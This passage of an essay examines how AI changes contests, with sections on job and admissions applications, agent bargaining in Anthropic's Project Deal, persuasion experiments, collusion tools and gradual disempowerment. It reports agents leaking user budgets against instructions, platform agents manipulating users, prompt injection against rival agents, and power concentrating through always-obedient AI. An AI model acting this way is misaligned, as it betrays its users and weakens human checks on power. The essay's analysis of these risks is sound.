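The same data show a contest for attention. Jobs attracted 29 applications on average before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Judging by their clicks, employers seriously considered about 12 of them before and 17 afterwards, so each application became less likely to get attention. The average time spent on an application fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes, but because there were more applications, the total time applicants spent per job rose from about 43 to 68 minutes. These totals are rough because many applications had no usable time record, and the platform may have grown for other reasons. Still, the increase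 is consistent with people putting the time they save back into competing.

Individual applicants still had reason to use AI. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform and found that access to its writing tool increased callbacks and improved weaker writers' letters most. Evidence is mixed on whether this helps people get work. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest improvements among weaker applicants but no increase in interviews, because AI mostly improved standard passages that recruiters cared less about.

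Not every writing aid makes hiring worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites one study in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate. It also cites a field experiment in which an older kind of writing assistance led to more hires and higher wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Perhaps the older software mainly removed mistakes that had little to do with the job. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, describes some conditions in which AI hides differences in skill and others in which it makes them clearer.

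Even if employers can still identify the best applicants, AI may make it more costly for those applicants to prove themselves. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows this in a theoretical model. Suppose recognition as a strong applicant is worth 10, and each unit of quality in an application costs a weak applicant 2 and a strong one 1. To stand out, the strong applicant has to produce just over 5 units, at a cost of about 5, because matching that would cost the weak applicant more than 10. If AI cuts the costs per unit to 1 and 0.8, the strong applicant has to produce just over 10 units, at a cost of about 8, and so pays more in total even though each unit costs less. AI companies can profit from this, because a tool that helps weak applicants makes strong ones buy more assistance.

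### Admissions essays

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications submitted to an American public policy master's programme between 2020 and 2025. The programme banned generative AI, and applicants signed a statement that they had not used it. Yet in 2025 a commercial detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants, including 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones.

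The essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity. But applicants who used AI in 2023 and 2024 were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who did not, or about 6 points less likely when compared with similar applicants whose essays were equally good. Other differences between the two groups may explain the gap. If the penalty is real, many applicants hurt their own chances by breaking the rule, unlike in the contest between Ann and Bob, where buying the tool helps the buyer.

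Admissions staff could often recognise AI writing without a detector. In an experiment, they gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, but a detector classified about a third of those essays as human-written. So an applicant who obeyed the ban could still get lower marks because other applicants' use of AI had made readers suspicious.

Writers may also hurt their own chances by using the same tools as everyone else. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of research papers on human-computer interaction, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. That similarity is a problem for an author who needs an editor to notice one manuscript among hundreds.

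### Gains that reach other people

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) argue that better thinking also benefits other people. They are objecting to the contest model, which can make any improvement look pointless. They reject what the philosopher Allen Buchanan called the Personal Goods Assumption, the belief that the benefits of biomedical enhancement go mainly to those who are enhanced (Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*).

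The objection is strongest when people compete by doing something useful. Suppose Ann and Bob lead research teams that compete for a grant by running pilot studies, and each unit of weighted effort produces findings worth 0.4 to the public. Without the tool, their combined effort of 50 gives the public 20. If both use the tool, the same effort counts as 150 and gives the public 60. The teams are still 10 worse off between them, but the public gains 40. If they compete by polishing their grant proposals instead, the teams still lose 10 and the public may gain nothing.

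The objection therefore applies better to gains in understanding and judgement than to gains in presentation. A medical student who uses AI to learn more anatomy may help her future patients, even if every other student does the same, but using it to improve her personal statement probably won't help them. Patients benefit when a better-prepared student gets the place, but the rejected applicant still doesn't become a doctor.

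*Enhancement and obsolescence* similarly argues that the worry about what it calls an enhanced rat race depends on how much of an enhancement's value is absolute and how much is positional, how fast the technology improves and whether people can update what they already have. AI users can switch to a newer model more easily than patients can replace an implant, but they may have to keep paying just to keep up.

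### Changing the contest

Employers and universities can assess applicants in ways that AI is less able to help with, such as interviews or supervised work trials. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, so that employers learn about people from their work. These methods take more staff time than reading application letters, and someone who already has a job may be unable to take a week off for a trial. Testing applicants without AI can also lead an employer to pick the wrong person for a job that people do with AI every day.

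Supervised tests may backfire. In Vaccari's model, a modest increase in testing can lead an AI company to stop serving strong applicants and start helping weak ones imitate them, so the employer learns less about applicants. Testing thorough enough to deter imitation on its own avoids this, but is likely to cost more.

Relying on qualifications and work history is cheaper. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that this becomes the best policy as applicants with similar records differ more in their ability to manipulate what they submit. But it shuts out newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of the workers who applied for jobs after ChatGPT appeared had never been hired on the platform. Observable characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Qian and Yu propose two tracks, one that accepts people with strong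 records directly and another that lets some of the rest compete through their written applications.

Employers who receive too many applications may let AI read them. Who gets the job could then depend on which AI assistant each applicant used. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that evaluators have this preference regardless of the candidate's quality.

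Limiting tools inside the contest would solve Ann and Bob's problem if both obeyed. Each would net 25 instead of 20, an unusual case where levelling down, or taking something away from those who have it, leaves nobody worse off. The master's programme shows how weak such a rule is without enforcement. After its staff saw the results, they overhauled the admissions process. Detectors can enforce a ban on AI in essays written at home, but they miss some AI writing and could lead to false accusations. Having applicants write in supervised rooms is more reliable, though supervision has its own drawbacks.

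Frank favours taxes to reduce positional spending, but a tax on the tool would have to be high. Neither Ann nor Bob would buy it at a price above 31.25. At a price of 25, exactly one of them would buy it and would win three times out of four. The tax would also fall on people who use the same tool to learn or to do useful work. *Assume the Positional*, a critique of Frank, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that other mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action.

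Adding prizes reduces how much people can lose, and the extra prize does not have to be large. If Ann and Bob's 100 is split into a first prize of 75 and a second prize of 25, they compete only for the difference of 50. Each spends 12.5 and nets 37.5 on average. Both still buy the tool for 5, which leaves them with 32.5 each instead of 20. However, people also make less effort, which is a loss when they compete by doing something useful.

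Some prizes can grow in number more easily than others. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) argues that good jobs are scarce in Hirsch's sense mostly at the very top. There can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but the number of companies isn't fixed, and employers in many skilled professions are looking for more people. A university can add places if it finds the money and teachers, though some applicants want a degree partly because few others have it. Attention is harder to expand. If an online journal publishes twice as many papers, its readers still have the same number of hours to read them.

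## Bargaining between AI agents of unequal quality

In a bargain, unlike a contest for a single prize, both sides can gain. Suppose Carla would sell her bicycle for anything above $60 and Dev would pay up to $100. A sale at any price in between benefits both, and their gains add up to $40, which economists call the surplus. At $80, they gain $20 each. If Dev gets an AI agent that talks Carla down to $65, he gains $35 and she gains $5. The agent has moved $15 from her to him without creating any new surplus. But if Carla and Dev would never have found each other without the agent, it has created the whole $40, and even Carla is $5 better off.

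To tell whether better agents harm the people who deal with them, we have to separate the money these agents shift to their own users from the additional trades they make possible.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways people's access to agents can differ. One is availability, which means being able to use even one agent. Some people may live where no company offers one or where the law forbids it. Others may have formal access but lack the money or skills to use an agent, or find that it works badly in their language.

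An agent's quality covers its intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most, since an agent that cannot reach a bank or a booking system can only give advice. Disposition is harder to rank, because aggression may help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service.

Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. A car buyer with one agent might get prices from three dealers, while a buyer with a hundred agents could bargain with a hundred dealers at once. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one better agent, but each additional near-identical copy helps less than the last.

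Sharp and colleagues call AI agents "delegates" and argue that they differ from tools in two ways. Someone who uses a tool still has to do the work, so their hours limit how much they get done, whereas someone with fifty agents is more like the head of a workforce. Agents also compete with each other, so a negotiation that used to depend on two people's skill may come to depend on whose agent is better.

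Both differences have precedents. Lawyers and brokers are delegates too, and rich people have always been able to hire better ones. Sharp and colleagues ask whether societies that tolerate this should hold AI agents to a stricter standard. The low cost of AI agents does seem new. Nobody hires a lawyer to haggle over a $12 purchase, but an agent could haggle over every purchase its owner makes. Cheap agents would help people who could never afford a broker, but they would also let a shop bargain with each customer separately, and customers who haggle badly would lose the protection of a fixed price.

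### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office joined a week-long market for their own belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave, and their answers shaped each agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

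Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the four differed. Agents in the real market closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

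In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in only five or six. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item across markets, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

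Suppose two Haiku agents would agree on $20 for an item. If the two price effects simply add up, the other pairings would agree on these prices:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku sells | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Opus sells | $22.68 | $20.23 |

If either side switches from Haiku to Opus, it gains and the other side loses the same amount. Someone who sold three items and bought three would do about $15 worse with Haiku than with Opus, and the people they traded with would do that much better. If both sides switch, the price changes by only 23 cents. Both sides then end up much like Ann and Bob after both bought the tool, unless better agents also create trades that wouldn't otherwise happen.

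Project Deal gives little sign that stronger agents increase the total number of deals. The two extra deals per Opus user may not have raised the total, because an Opus agent may have bought things that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought. Anthropic counted 782 deals across the four markets, including 186 in the real market, where every agent was Opus. The other three markets, one all-Opus and two mixed, averaged about 199. Unless the second all-Opus market closed at least 224 deals, the mixed markets averaged more deals than the real one. This rough check suggests that the stronger agents won some of their extra deals at the expense of weaker ones.

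The number of deals is also a poor measure of their value. A trade creates value only if the buyer wants the item more than the seller does, and the man with two identical snowboards may not have wanted the second one at all.

Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where both ends meant unfair to one side, and gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the results of all four markets before answering, but not which model had represented them. Still, some may have judged correctly that a deal was good for them. Someone who gets $38 for a bicycle worth $10 to them has gained $28, whether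 or not a better agent could have got $65.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues for low stakes. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Nobody lost money to a stronger model, because the real market used only Opus. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits if customers believe the more expensive one gets better deals.

Some of the figures probably exaggerate the gap too. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 Anthropic estimated for the same item, so the two groups of buyers probably bought different things. Anthropic adds that even its same-item estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

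### Larger purchases and plainer mistakes

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated negotiations over electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Buyers' budgets ranged from below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

One study estimated what a weak agent costs its user by comparing deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, with deals in which one side used GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weak agents earned 7% to 14% less.

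Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their figures measure the price buyers paid, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a dealer buys something for 80 and sells it for 86 instead of 100, the dealer receives 14% less, but the profit falls by 70%, from 20 to 6. The paper's percentages come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, with an average payment of around $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties may account for most of the difference.

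A better model helped buyers and sellers about equally in Project Deal, but in this simulation the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. One possible reason is that both sides in the simulation started from a known retail price, which a strong seller could defend, while a used item such as an old bicycle has no such price.

An agent can also get the best prices without making the most profit. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer in both roles, but as a seller it completed fewer deals than most other models. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit because it got good prices and still closed enough sales. An agent that holds out too long can lose a deal that would have benefited both people.

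The weak agents also made plainer mistakes. The smaller of the two Qwen models agreed to pay more than the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, versus less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. This happened mostly when budgets were small, so it would hurt the people who can least afford it. Some agents revealed their user's budget, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and then accepted a price above retail. But agents with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, so some rich users could pay more than poor ones for the same item.

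Several of these models were already old in 2025, and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions simple, so today's agents probably make fewer such errors. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, points out that firms can use agents to negotiate with suppliers they could never afford to approach one by one, which multiplies both the gains and any systematic errors. A human buyer who misjudges one contract may do better on the next, but a firm could repeat its agent's mistake in thousands before anyone notices.

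### What people tell their agents

Instructions made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave that instruction did not pay less. Imas, Lee and Misra found almost the opposite in *Agentic Interactions* (2026).

The participants wrote instructions for agents that would buy and sell the same used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, both sides gained nothing. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a larger bonus if their agents did well. They all had the same goal and figures, so differences in their results could not come from how much they wanted the car.

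When people instructed AI agents to negotiate over a car for them, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated themselves. The wording of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and people's measured characteristics about 17%. Gender and personality helped predict how well someone's agent did, even though the agent had no information about either. A better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

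The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic compared instructions only by how aggressive they were, while Imas and colleagues compared whole strategies that people had been free to test and improve. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in the same way, which may have removed much of the difference in people's skill at writing instructions.

The price a seller tells an agent to ask for is also an instruction, and it did matter. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic concluded that aggressive instructions had no significant effect only after adjusting for those prices.

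The design of Project Deal also made the effect of the model easier to detect than the effect of instructions. Many participants had both models, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each. To study instructions, it had to compare different people selling different things, and 69 people may be too few to show a modest effect.

A competition at MIT supports the view that instructions matter when people put effort into them. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. The school's article *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. Prompt injection, which means hiding a command in a message so that the other side's agent obeys it, could also be highly effective, but any gains from it come at the other side's expense.

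If a short interview can replace skill at writing instructions, companies could offer every user an interview. That would narrow differences in machine fluency, but people who could afford a better model would still have an advantage.

### Bargains that cost too much today

Unequal agents may still be better than none if they make new kinds of bargain possible. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. It draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, but Krier thinks agents could remove most of the expense and effort. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent learns that the family of a child with asthma charges a fee for diesel fumes on their street, and works out whether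 to pay or take another route.

Suppose a factory could earn $50,000 by increasing its emissions, which would cost each of its 1,000 neighbours $80. The total harm is $80,000, so the neighbours could pay the factory $60 each to leave its emissions as they are, and both sides would be better off. The deal won't happen if organising it costs each neighbour $100, but it could if AI agents cut that cost to $1.

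Cheaper bargaining may therefore help the weaker side more. The factory could always afford a negotiator, whereas a thousand neighbours had no practical way to act together. Krier compares a coalition of the neighbours' agents to a union. Its members could also share the cost of one very good agent, though that is less useful to someone selling a bicycle alone.

Better bargaining does not decide who should pay whom. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the factory would have to pay $80,000 for their permission. It won't, so its emissions stay the same and each neighbour keeps the $61. Krier accepts that the starting rights determine who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs cash. He leaves the starting rights to existing law and democratic decisions. A neighbour who can't spare $60 gains little from an agent that accurately reports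 how much she can afford.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate and agree on contracts. But they warn of congestion and of prices that are harder to compare, and they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. Congestion has already occurred in job applications, where employers had more proposals to read once writing them became easier.

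Krier expects good agents to become so cheap that nearly everyone can have one, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than an ordinary person's. The comparison works for tasks such as filling in a form, but less well for haggling, because a phone does not get worse when the person at the other end buys a better one. In Project Deal, a Haiku seller got $2.45 less for the same item when the buyer switched to Opus.

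### Whose side the agent is on

All of this assumes that an agent works for the person who uses it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that by default it will work for a platform, a company like Amazon or Google that stands between users and the people or businesses they deal with. Such an agent could favour the platform's own products, or those of sellers who pay for advertising. It could also use what it knows about its user to manipulate them. Users would find it hard to switch, because a new agent wouldn't have years of experience with them.

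Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build agent advocates instead. Like a lawyer, an agent advocate would represent only its user. It could run on the user's own device or an encrypted private cloud, and deal directly with the other side's agent. Kapoor and colleagues also call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards that let different agents work together, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

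Loyalty can matter more than the qualities that Sharp and colleagues list. Dev is better off with a mediocre agent that shows him both a $70 bicycle and a $90 one than with a brilliant agent that hides the cheaper one because the other seller pays it a commission. But people may have to give up some bargaining strength to get a loyal agent. When Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen models of different sizes, the larger ones got better deals. A model small enough to run on a phone may protect its user's privacy but lose to a merchant's large model in a data centre. A private cloud could run a larger model, at a higher price.

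An advocate also needs access to the places where people buy and sell. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe how platforms keep agents out with technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits. They think a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both its user and the platform. Under that rule, a platform could admit its own agents and turn away those that bargain hardest against it.

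Pattison and colleagues propose that people who may use a service should normally be free to send an agent in their place. Agents would have to identify themselves, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. Platforms could still restrict agents to prevent concrete harm, but only by the least restrictive means. Platforms have some legitimate reasons to restrict agents, since automated traffic can overload a website and criminals can pose as someone's agent.

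### Protecting the weaker side

A guaranteed baseline agent would mainly help people who have none. Krier compares it to a public defender, paid for by governments or charities. Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger version, universal basic agency, which holds that justice entitles every citizen to an agent of sufficient quality. In Project Deal, everyone had an agent and Haiku's users still got worse prices, which shows the limits of guaranteeing access alone.

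How good the baseline agent has to be depends on the task. To fill in a benefit claim or compare shop prices, people may need only a competent agent, because nobody is bargaining against it. For haggling, the baseline would have to rise as the best agents improve, but even a modest agent can protect its user by looking for other offers. If Dev's agent finds a similar bicycle for $75, Carla's agent cannot get more than $75 from him, however capable it is. The baseline agent also has to be reliable, because one that overspends in 12% of cases could be worse than none.

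A marketplace could also match agents by capability, as boxing matches fighters by weight. The price table suggests that this would remove most of the advantage of a better model. But it would prevent useful trades. If the only person who wants Carla's bicycle has a stronger agent, keeping them apart destroys a surplus of $40 to prevent a transfer of perhaps $15. Matching would work especially badly for consumers, who often have to deal with companies that can afford better agents.

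The marketplace could instead give everyone the same model. This would avoid splitting the market, but the results of Imas and colleagues suggest that differences in instructions would still produce unequal deals. It would also make everyone depend on an agent that the marketplace controls, which Kapoor and colleagues want to avoid.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, prefer mediation. They treat the design of agents as a game in which each side's best choice can lead to a result that is bad for everyone, and argue that mediators should steer the game towards social welfare. A simple mediator could ask Carla and Dev for their limits and set the price halfway between the two. If both answer honestly, the price is $80. But if Dev claims he can pay only $70, the price falls to $65, so a user whose agent is better at bluffing still gains.

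Disclosure seems an obvious response to Project Deal, where people didn't notice that they had a weaker agent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the study by Zhu and colleagues, would like firms to be more open about their use of AI. People who know that their agent is weak can pay for a better one, set a firm minimum price or handle an important sale themselves. But if everyone upgrades, prices end up close to where they started and AI companies keep the extra fees. Telling the other side is also risky, because a seller who learns that a buyer has a weak agent may push harder.

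Telling people how their price compares with what others paid for something similar may be more useful, because it would reveal the effect of bad instructions as well as of a weak model. This is practical for a common car, but less so for a painting someone made at home.

A legal duty of loyalty could forbid companies that provide agents from taking secret commissions or disclosing a user's budget. This would stop a strong agent from working against its own user, but it would not make a weak agent better. It could also increase transfers between users, since a strong and loyal agent will take whatever it can from the other side. The law would therefore also have to limit what agents may do for their users. Krier already rules out fraud, and prompt injection seems a good candidate for prohibition too.

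A duty is also useful only if the agent can keep to it. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to stay within budget, but some overspent. A bank or payment service could prevent this by refusing any payment above a limit the user sets, which would protect people with cheap agents as well as people with expensive ones.

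## Persuasion, coordination and political power

Influence over others becomes power over them when they can no longer refuse. Carla can turn down Dev's offer and keep her bicycle, however good his agent is. But people who lose an election have to live under the winner's laws, and people under a dictatorship may have no way out. AI could contribute to this kind of power by changing many people's minds, helping a small group act together against everyone else, or doing work that used to depend on people who could refuse to do it.

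### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then chatted by text with either a person or an AI model, without knowing which, and rated the position again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could separate the effect of persuasion from other changes in the ratings.

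Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

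| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with AI in the same experiment. By that measure, debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI for two four-hour sessions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

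AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

It is less clear how much more persuasive AI becomes by tailoring its arguments to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, whereas earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. If tailoring helps, companies with a lot of data about voters have a further advantage.

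The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up, so a campaign with a fast AI system might beat one that has a stronger case but relies on human volunteers.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

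Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When people made a new choice about donations four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

The conditions also favored AI. Everyone communicated in text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. They were strangers to the participants, so a friend or a family doctor might have done better. Outside a paid study, few voters will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign.

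### When one side has the system, and when both do

Among participants who at first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Suppose 10,000 voters in a town are split 5,200 to 4,800 over a new bypass, and the smaller side arranges one conversation with each of 500 opponents. If human persuaders win over 30% of them, the side gains 150 votes and still loses 5,050 to 4,950. If AI wins over 48%, the side gains 240 votes and wins 5,040 to 4,960. But if the AI conversations take place ten months before the vote and only 14% of the effect lasts, as in the study, the side gains about 34 votes and loses.

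If the other side uses the same system on 500 of its own opponents, 240 people switch in each direction and the original majority stands. Both sides have then paid for a tool that did not change the result, much like Ann and Bob in their contest for a prize. Real campaigns may not cancel out exactly, because one side may reach more people. The experiments also did not test what happens when two AI systems argue for opposite positions with the same person.

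The number of conversations may matter more than the quality of each one. Ten thousand 14-minute conversations take about 2,300 hours, which would cost around £327,000 at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid canvassers. An AI system could hold many of these conversations at once for much less. This could help a small charity that could never afford canvassers, and it could also help a rich campaign talk to every voter several times.

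Even when everyone has equal access to AI models, the supplier still has influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company that controls the best models can decide which positions they will argue for. If a model writes well in favor of a proposed bypass but declines to argue against it, only the bypass's supporters benefit, even though both sides have the same subscription.

In experiments, AI has out-persuaded experts in text conversations, and campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. Claims that AI will decide major elections or keep anyone in power are still forecasts.

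### Tools for agreement and tools for collusion

People who already agree may still fail to act together, because organising takes time and they can't be sure that others will keep their word. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI tools that could help. One would interview 3 to 300 people privately, work out where they agree and propose a decision, then revise it until everyone could accept it. Others would negotiate deals, settle disputes or introduce people who want compatible things. Forethought considers the interviewing tool fairly feasible, since a 2024 system called the Habermas Machine did something similar. High-stakes negotiation and arbitration would need more security and neutrality than current systems offer.

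The same tools could help people make agreements that harm everyone else. Forethought warns of price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots. Suppose each of a town's three bakeries sells 1,000 loaves a week at a profit of 50p a loaf, earning £500. If all three raise the price by 50p and still sell 900 loaves each, they each earn £900. But a bakery that secretly offers a 10p discount might sell 1,500 loaves at a profit of 90p and earn £1,350. Each baker knows the others are tempted to do this, so the agreement may soon collapse.

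Now suppose an AI intermediary reads all three bakeries' sales records, reveals only whether somebody cheated, and takes £500 from anyone who did. A bakery that cheats then makes £850, less than the £900 it makes by keeping to the agreement. So the cartel holds, and the town pays 50p more for every loaf. Forethought calls this kind of tool confidential monitoring. Two countries could also use it to verify an arms agreement without showing each other their military secrets.

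Open AI tools for coordination probably favour large groups, but confidential ones may favour small groups. Easier coordination should help a thousand people living near a factory more than three bakers, who can simply meet in a pub. But while a residents' campaign works mostly in the open, a conspiracy has to stay hidden, and anyone who helps arrange it might report it. An AI intermediary that keeps secrets reduces the number of people who have to know.

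Forethought calls versions of these tools "defence-favoured" if developers have designed them with such abuses in mind. It favours, for example, tools that let citizens check what public institutions are doing without exposing sensitive information. It sees a difficult trade-off in tools that introduce people to each other. If information about what people want is widely available, states and companies can use it for surveillance, but if it is completely private, criminals can use the tools to find partners. Forethought suggests filters that control who sees which data, but it is unsure how best to solve the problem. It expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because they would help the rest of society organise against abuse, but it has not yet seen a convincing analysis of which ones.

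People can also disagree about whether a particular agreement is collusion. Forethought hopes that better coordination would let AI developers choose caution over a race, but fears that developers could also collude against everyone else. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement to test models for longer could protect the public and also protect the companies from new competitors. Outsiders can better judge whether an agreement is collusion if it is public and they can check how companies apply it.

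### People who can refuse

A small group has so far needed many other people to carry out its plans, however well it coordinates. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need is a large part of why states serve their citizens. Governments have needed workers to tax, officials to run the administration and soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Elections matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this practical dependence may matter more.

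A government's need for people to carry out its orders also gives the public some protection where there are no fair elections. An official can apply a harsh rule leniently, and a soldier can refuse to shoot. Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 officers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. If AI systems that always obey replace 95 of them, the chance rises to 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90%. Real officers don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and fear can silence a whole unit, but a plan that needs fewer people generally has fewer chances to fail.

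Companies also need their workers' cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to operate and that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Workers can strike, resign or talk to a journalist. An employer that relies on AI agents has to convince far fewer people that its aims are acceptable.

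Kulveit and colleagues' closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources rather than from taxing its people. Such a government needs its citizens less and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The pattern is real, but it doesn't settle how AI would affect governments. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, so the institutions a country already has seem to matter too.

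There is little evidence that AI has begun to remove this check. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall may have other causes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and none has replaced its soldiers and police with machines. The loss of the check on a national scale is a forecast, although it would follow quite directly if AI ever did most of the work.

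Kulveit and colleagues also warn that citizens might not notice their relative influence shrinking, because they could be getting richer in absolute terms, with less crime and better public services. Payments from the state could replace lost wages, but people who live on them would have no labour to withhold if the state ignored them. Power could pass to AI systems rather than to a small group of people, and no one would effectively direct those systems because humans cannot follow so many decisions made so fast.

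### How a small group could take over

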